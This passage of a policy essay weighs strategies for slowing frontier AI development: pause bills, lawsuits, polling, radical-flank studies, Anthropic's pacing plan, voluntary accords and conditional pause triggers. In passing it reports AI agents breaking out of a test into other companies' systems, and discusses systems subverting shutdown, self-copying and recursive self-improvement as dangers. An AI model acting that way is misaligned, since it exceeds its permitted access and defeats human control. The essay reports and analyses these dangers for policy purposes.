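The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. It would monitor frontier systems for dangerous abilities, supervise the removal of those abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban or the pause could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

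The sponsors' press release and summary differ on how the bill would treat systems that can subvert shutdown commands. The press release, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes them among the systems the bill would ban. According to the summary, the agency would supervise the removal of that ability, so a company might be able to keep the rest of the model.

The press release also quotes promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if they could no longer make their systems safe, and a similar commitment Anthropic made in 2023. This is a clever argument for a ban because it presents the law as enforcing what the companies had already agreed to do. However, the companies promised only conditional pauses, and the bill would pause advanced AI immediately.

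### The lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. Their complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, and the companies' own statements that the technology could one day destroy humanity (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

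The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists some of the business practices they consider unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

A lawsuit skips most of Elmore's steps because it needs to persuade a judge instead of the public, but the plaintiffs are still thinking about the public. Public Citizen, one of the four plaintiffs, announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), and the headline mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction. That is probably the better headline, because more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

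The companies will presumably answer that a warning about future systems doesn't make today's research illegal. Even a complete victory would bind only the five defendants and leave Chinese developers free to continue.

### How politicians responded

Before the November 2026 midterms, Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 about Sanders' call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Its article *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* reports that only one answered the question directly and none endorsed a halt. About half didn't reply, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg.

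Almost nobody criticised the idea either. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest when he said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" Supporters could take this as a sign that the idea has become more acceptable, since politicians usually feel free to mock ideas their voters find ridiculous. But candidates risk nothing by staying silent, and several may have been waiting for the election results, as the Democratic pollster Adam Carlson suggested to Axios.

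Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed out that she was leading the data centre moratorium in the House, but declined to comment on halting AI development. Campaigners therefore shouldn't assume that support for a moratorium on data centres will carry over to one on the technology itself.

Politicians' opinions on data centres changed quickly. In late 2025, most Democrats whom reporters asked about Sanders' proposed moratorium rejected it. Less than a year later, New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres, and candidates in both parties were calling for pauses. They included Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, and Amy Acton, the Democratic nominee for governor of Ohio.

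This is the best example campaigners have of an extreme proposal becoming ordinary. It is weaker evidence that Sanders caused the change, because local anger over electricity bills was growing at the same time and would have pushed politicians the same way. Campaigns to halt AI development have no comparable grievance to draw on.

At PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, a member, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support, which gives PauseAI a reason to keep organising. In the United States, Swenson reports, the Democrats who won control of Congress in November have stressed the need to regulate AI. That suggests Congress will consider binding safeguards before it considers a halt.

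### Objections from people who share the worry

Some people who support a pause think campaigning for one is a poor political strategy. They point out that opponents of new housing have blocked much of it through planning rules without demanding that all building stop. Campaigners could similarly ask that companies prove their models safe before releasing them, which sounds reasonable to people who would never join a movement against AI. Polls give this view some support. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, a federal regulator was clearly more popular than a six-month pause.

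Defenders of the pause reply that housing is an easier target because builders are weaker than AI companies and nobody worries about China building homes faster. They prefer the example of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025. A target of 2050 later became mainstream, though this doesn't prove that the protests caused the change. A stronger reply is that strictly requiring proof would itself pause development until researchers worked out how to supply it. Campaigners who demand proof because it sounds gentler than a pause then have to answer Leahy and Gabe.

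Another objection is that companies under public pressure may put their effort into whatever looks safe, because the public can't judge technical safety research. At worst, they would replace their safety researchers with lawyers and publicists. Governments are tempted to do the same. Critics compare this to bans on plastic straws, which are easy to notice but do little for the environment. They also suggest that if the public turned against one widely used training method, companies might replace it with a more dangerous one that the public hasn't heard of.

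People who make this objection often favour a conditional pause but doubt that a mass campaign could explain one in a slogan of about five words.

Companies can respond to public pressure without changing what they do, but this danger is greater for vague demands than for a halt. A company can publish a report on "responsible AI" and keep its plans, whereas inspectors can check whether it has stopped a large training run. Public pressure can also help the experts. Elmore argued that companies facing a suspicious public would have more reason to let independent testers examine their models.

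A halt also has a loophole, the exception for safety research. The leading companies could set up an approved safety consortium, shut down their competitors' work and carry on with their own. Critics compare this to the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American agency that was supposed to protect the public from railway companies but, on some accounts, ended up protecting the railways from competition. PauseAI's leaders accept that others could capture their movement. They hope to prevent this with a precise demand, trained local leaders and a licence that lets them take the name away from any group that strays from the movement's aims. Those measures might protect PauseAI, but they don't give it control over what Congress writes into a bill.

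A campaign can also fail and damage milder proposals. *Explaining the Joke* lists several versions of this worry: that campaigners will use up politicians' goodwill too early, that they will look alarmist if no disaster comes, and that no government will act before a serious accident. It answers that people interpret an accident through ideas they already have, so somebody has to spread those ideas beforehand. Waiting also makes a halt harder because more businesses come to depend on AI.

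The events of 2026 fit that answer fairly well. In July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and within two months Sanders and Casar had announced a bill that drew on years of campaigning. So far there is also little evidence that calls for a pause have discredited milder proposals. Support for testing and auditing AI hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, and large majorities still wanted safety standards in September 2026. Nobody can say whether support would have been higher without the campaign, and a defeat in Congress could do more damage than a few small protests.

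Elmore's greatest fear was that the issue would become partisan. She imagined Donald Trump saying "Pause AI" and his opponents rejecting the idea overnight. Sanders is now its best-known supporter, so the risk is that Republicans will reject it instead. That hasn't obviously happened yet, since most Republicans supported the Sanders–Casar proposal in the September poll that found 68% support overall.

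### Whether radicals help moderates

Campaigners often expect a demand for a halt to be useful even if it fails, because of the radical flank effect. Researchers have tested this effect in other movements.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the goals and tactics of the first group and described the second, a moderate one, in the same words to everyone.

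In the climate experiment, a moderate first group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, and a radical one wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Moderate tactics meant peaceful marches and teaching events. Radical tactics meant damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones at their employees' cars. Average support for the second group came out as follows:

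| First group | Support for the moderates, animal rights | Support for the moderates, climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate goal, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical goal, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate goal, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical goal, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Overall, radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate one, which used a different scale. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 54% of the time.

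In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

Radical goals had no clear effect on support for moderate groups. Averaged over both kinds of tactics, a radical goal changed that support by 0.03 points in one experiment and 0.5 in the other. PauseAI has a far-reaching goal but keeps its protests legal and peaceful, which puts it in the second row of the table. Support for moderate groups was slightly higher in that row than in the first in both experiments, but chance could explain the differences. The experiments therefore don't show that PauseAI's demand helps moderate groups, and they give PauseAI no good reason to adopt tactics that it rejects on principle.

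Evidence from a real campaign suggests something similar. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week. Social Change Lab, a research group, had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after the protests, and a 2024 study was based on the results. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, with a larger rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

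Only about a third of that increase, or a little under one percentage point of the 2.6, seems to come from the protest. On the survey's scales, a one-point rise in awareness of Just Stop Oil went with a 0.09-point rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21, which predicts a rise in support of about 0.02, but support rose by 0.06. The United Nations climate summit took place at the same time and may explain much of the rest.

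Support for climate policies also rose, but Social Change Lab found no sign that the protest caused this. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were slightly less likely to have moved towards those policies, although that result could be due to chance. A campaign can apparently make a moderate organisation more popular without winning people over to its policies.

Later work is consistent with this. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes two studies, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 British adults. In both, disruptive protests put people off the activists but did not reduce support for climate action. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, says only that a radical faction can "sometimes" help a moderate one.

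The effect would probably be weaker for AI. Participants in these studies considered the radical and moderate groups together, which sharpens the contrast, whereas few people could name an AI group of either kind. Opponents will also try to blur the difference, and Simpson and colleagues warn that the effect could shrink or even reverse if opponents convince the public that the factions are one group.

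Safeguards also have little room to become more popular, since most polls already put their support between about 65% and 85%. If calls for a halt help safeguards, it will probably be because legislators want something milder to vote for. None of these studies measured how legislators react to such calls.

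## Campaigning for binding safeguards and for both at once

Other people who fear advanced AI would rather advise officials and companies than protest against them. They ask for testing, safety standards, outside review and sometimes funding for technical safety work. Most expect development to continue and want to influence how it is done.

### The inside strategy

Officials need help drafting rules, and companies are more likely to give access to testers who aren't trying to shut them down. Some advocates also believe that good regulation often begins as one company's practice, which a government later requires of all companies, though their evidence is mostly anecdotal.

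Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, made an older argument for research money in a 2023 conversation with Holly Elmore, which jacobjacob published as *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles accepted that a pause would be better than no pause, but wasn't convinced that campaigning for one would help. Speeding up alignment research was the one thing that had always seemed obviously right to him. He thought inventions such as birth control and cheap renewable energy did more than activists to make political change possible, and that one of the best things activists did was win funding for the research behind them. Elmore doubted that research alone could solve the problem in the five years that might remain.

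A legislature can fund research without forbidding anything, which gives companies little reason to fight the funding but also gives voters little reason to notice it. The best-known proposals of 2026 were mostly about duties on companies instead.

Supporters of this strategy think it fits public opinion because voters in an AI Policy Institute survey preferred guardrails to a ban by 66% to 21%. In the same survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Half would let states regulate AI until Congress acts, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar states from regulating AI.

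These results support binding rules over whatever officials and companies can agree on. Most voters also preferred required reviews to voluntary ones, so an insider who accepts voluntary promises is settling for what those voters consider second best.

### From the employees' letter to the accord

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published proposals for regulating companies like themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found OpenAI's proposal lopsided because it described preemption, under which federal law would override state law, in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and outside assessors that the rules would depend on.

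Anthropic's version, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, included independent evaluators, and governments and industry would ensure they had enough funding. Quartz (2026) reported that companies would have to test their models and publish summaries of the results, and that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into other companies' systems. More than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed it. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

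The word "if" made the letter easy to sign, both for people who wanted to slow down immediately and for people who expected never to need the tools. OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The letter is good evidence that many insiders take the danger seriously, since a slowdown could cost them money, but not that they wanted a slowdown in July.

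The letter did address a real obstacle, the disadvantage a company faces if it slows down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is about this problem. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Tools for checking that rivals have slowed down would help with both a halt and milder rules.

On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stopped making his support for a slowdown conditional. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The heads of several rivals agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not, and officials in Washington called the danger a hoax, according to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

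Seventeen days later, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. They also note that Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". If a poll now uses the term without defining it, some respondents may think it includes chatbots.

The accord is voluntary. Companies promised internal controls, internal and independent audits, and oversight by their boards. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

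In December, after a meeting with Trump's AI task force, the companies set deadlines for their promises. They agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, with dates in January 2027 for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Deadlines make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, but they don't measure the quality of an audit, and each company will hire the auditor who judges it.

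### What Amodei proposed in November

On November 30 Amodei published a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or outside testers with a government licence, would test the models. The government could block a release or a training run.
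- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- An agency would block models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

The second and fifth parts would write a conditional pause into law. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls them close to a licence to train and thinks they got too little attention. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

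The waiting period got most of the headlines. It is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor without human involvement. Amodei suggested an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

How much delay would that cause? Less than 60 to 90 days, because researchers could keep working with their older models. If a new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did, then

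delay = wait × (1 − 1/k)

With *k* at 2, a 90-day wait delays development by 45 days. If the new model is only 1.3 times as fast, the delay is about 21 days. The greater benefit may be the head start for safety researchers and testers, if they can use the new model while the people building its successor cannot.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better defences against misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and over 100 more will follow. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely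 more than a few months apart.

A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders published their own essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Those limits would rise only as developers prove their safeguards work. Parekh points out that the essay did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

### Capture, weak promises and racing

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to its advantage. Amodei acknowledged in September that critics had long accused Anthropic of it. One version of the charge is that large companies want rules only they can afford to follow. That doesn't fit the November plan very well, because the plan would exempt small companies. But a newcomer that caught up with the incumbents would face an agency used to dealing with them.

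Preemption is the more serious worry, because a company can offer a modest federal law in exchange for the removal of stronger state ones. Mowshowitz examined a leaked draft bill from Anthropic in October and judged that it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Anyone asked to endorse a federal safety bill should probably read its preemption clause first.

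The critics have a good case for their second objection, that the promises are too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that AI nobody can stop is six model generations away. Six waits of 14 days would then delay it by 84 days if no progress at all were made during the waits. By the formula above, with each model doubling the speed of research, the delay would be 42 days.

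Supporters reply that voluntary steps can lead to compulsory ones. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Critics can also quote companies' promises, as Sanders and Casar did when they announced their bill. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, and companies could easily meet the accord's deadlines without it becoming law.

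The hardest objection to answer is that talk of safety helps AI companies justify racing. Häggström compares them to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down a little when the only sensible thing is to stop. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome whether or not its rivals do. Advocates of this position call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

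Amodei calls his answer a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic recruits someone attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these conversations, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. This works only while people want to join Anthropic, and he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

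There is a little evidence that restraint can spread. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, the month of Amodei's first essay. But it may have had its own reasons, and two short delays are much less than a halt. Häggström is right that one company should stop first if that would lead others to follow. But if the others would take its customers and researchers instead, stopping alone would gain little time and the company would lose its influence.

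Someone who hopes that "pacing" will lead to a halt can use the same word as someone who thinks it will speed AI up. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports pacing on the ground that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

### "Not until it is shown safe"

Some campaigners try to unite supporters of a halt with supporters of safeguards by putting the burden of proof on developers, as Elmore proposed in 2023. Safety researchers can support this demand too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, wants a pause until alignment and security have improved greatly.

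The demand had 82% support in the June survey, and it lets campaigners avoid arguing about whether the end point is a ban or a licence. They face that argument again when legislators have to decide what counts as proof. Miles also worried that if companies had to show that an ordinary AI product had no problems at all, society would be slower to find and fix the problems the product did have.

Without an agreed test, a demand for binding safeguards can turn out to be too easy to meet or impossible. Companies will push for a weak standard, and opponents will call a strict one a ban in disguise. Campaigners can reduce both dangers by publishing a draft standard early. For instance, a model might pass if an outside team with full access to it spent three months trying to make it resist being switched off and failed, although another team might still succeed.

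### A pause with a named trigger

For example, a conditional pause might begin when a model can complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself onto new computers, with 80% reliability.

Such a rule requires less of people at first than an immediate halt, because nobody has to give up anything they are doing now. Even an optimist can agree to stop if a particular danger appears, and researchers can study more capable models before the pause begins. But the rule leaves unclear how close the trigger is, so an optimist and a pessimist may both support it while expecting the pause to begin at very different times.

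Anthropic's situation shows how awkward this becomes. Its safety policy sets a threshold called "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it when AI capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and that contribution is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it.

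Cotra's judgement draws on an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. If a law required companies to stop at 2 times, METR's best estimate would be roughly at the limit, and the outcome would depend on how the law treated uncertainty. Companies would have to stop if regulators could act whenever the top of the range exceeded 2, but could continue if the bottom had to exceed it. METR also used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, which may not be the period Anthropic meant in its policy.

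A named trigger needs a baseline, a method of measurement, an independent judge and a rule for uncertain results, and it has to be hard to change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with policies of this general kind, and noted that developers may update them as they learn more. Such updates are reasonable when a policy rests on new science, but they also let a company change a threshold it is about to reach.

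### Radicals, moderates and everyone else's grievances

Another strategy is to divide the work between radical and moderate groups. Miles liked this because it would let people say what they believe. In 2023 there were so few groups that each had to cover a wide range of opinion, and he wanted enough of them for people to argue in the open. By October 2026 a new public movement, Team Human, had added another position, demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

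Experiments on radical flanks give only weak evidence that a moderate group benefits from having a radical one alongside it. Having both may work best when they really disagree. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei criticised people who had spoken about AI risk in quasi-religious terms and had called for extreme action without enough evidence. Campaigners for a halt may resent that criticism, but it makes it harder for opponents to present everyone who worries about AI as a single group.

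Dividing the labour between moderates and protesters makes it unclear who can make a deal. A legislator who grants the moderates' demands may expect the protests to end, though the protesters never agreed to stop. Moderates can also settle too early, for a much weaker law than the pressure on legislators would have allowed. The groups could guard against this by publishing a short list of terms they would all oppose, such as a federal law that cancels stronger state laws. If they coordinate in secret, or if the moderates privately want a halt and deny it, exposure would damage them all.

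Alliances with people worried about jobs, children or data centres can bring in far more supporters than warnings of extinction can. Elmore was comfortable with such alliances because she thought there were many good reasons to pause AI development. Miles warned her that if campaigners give three arguments, their opponents can answer the weakest one and appear to have won.

An alliance can make support for a safety law look larger than it is. It is likely to break up when one partner gets what it came for:

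| Ally's main concern | A win that could end the alliance | What that win does about powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Money for retraining | Nothing |
| Children | Age checks on chatbots | Very little |
| Data centres | Lower electricity bills, or a different site | Nothing |

Campaigners should therefore look for measures that both partners need. Liability is promising because under Amodei's plan companies could still be sued even if they complied with safety rules, which matters both to a parent whose child was harmed and to someone who fears a catastrophe. It is harder to find common measures with people who object to data centres. Parekh notes that capability thresholds, unlike limits on computing power, wouldn't directly reduce demand for chips, so these people would gain little from them.

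### Choosing one demand for one legislature

Imagine a small nonprofit in California that can afford one campaign in 2027. On December 8, 2026, state legislators introduced two AI bills, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support both but are more excited about SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, because they think it could slow AI development. (They had advised one of its sponsors.)

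SB 27 would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It would cap the share of computing power they use for frontier research and impose a waiting period after a model's weights last changed. During that period, a company could test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work, but not use it to automate frontier research.

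The nonprofit could campaign for the cap, the wait, a complete pause or money for safety research. Before choosing, its staff write down five things:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Goal | Outsiders test each new frontier model before it helps to build the next one |
| Audience | Undecided state senators |
| Strongest opposing option | Keep the state's 2025 AI safety law, rely on the accord's auditors and wait for Congress |
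| Evidence that would count | A state poll that offers this option, and written commitments from senators |
| Sign to change course | A wait under 30 days, company-chosen testers, or no Senate vote by the end of June |

The group's goal comes first because it affects which measure to choose. Suppose a company releases two models a year, each making research 1.3 times as fast, and must wait 60 days each time. By the earlier formula, this delays research by about 28 days a year. Suppose instead that the cap halves the computing power for research. Gan assumes that quadrupling this power doubles the speed of research, so halving it would slow research by 29%, a delay of about three and a half months a year. A group that mainly wanted delay should choose the cap, but this group wants outside testing, which the cap doesn't provide.

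The waiting period doesn't guarantee testing either, since it only leaves time for tests. The nonprofit therefore decides to support it with one amendment, that the period ends only after an independent tester has reported. Its demand is that developers not use a new model to help build the next one until outsiders have tested it.

Whom campaigners need to persuade depends on how many votes they need. An ordinary bill needs 21 of California's 40 senators. But SB 27's limits would begin on April 1, 2027, and California laws normally take effect the January after they pass unless two thirds of each house vote for an earlier start. Either the limits will start later or supporters will need 27 senators, which means persuading people who are in no hurry to regulate AI.

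Even without the amendment, those senators can point to California's existing safety law and the auditors Washington has arranged. The nonprofit should answer that companies hire those auditors and that the accord gives nobody the power to stop a model. Its poll should also describe the opposing option as its own supporters would. With 1,000 interviews and a design effect of 1.7, a lead of less than about 8 points could be chance. The staff agree in advance to go ahead with their demand if it leads by more than that, to drop it if it trails by more than that, and otherwise to decide based on the senators' written commitments.

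One of the nonprofit's signs for changing course would lead it to demand more. If testers find that a new model can evade human control, a waiting period will no longer be enough, and the nonprofit will ask for a pause. If companies respond to the bill by moving their research to another state, it will take the demand to Congress. The staff give the list of signs to a board member who isn't working on the campaign, because people who have spent six months on a bill can usually find a reason to accept another amendment.
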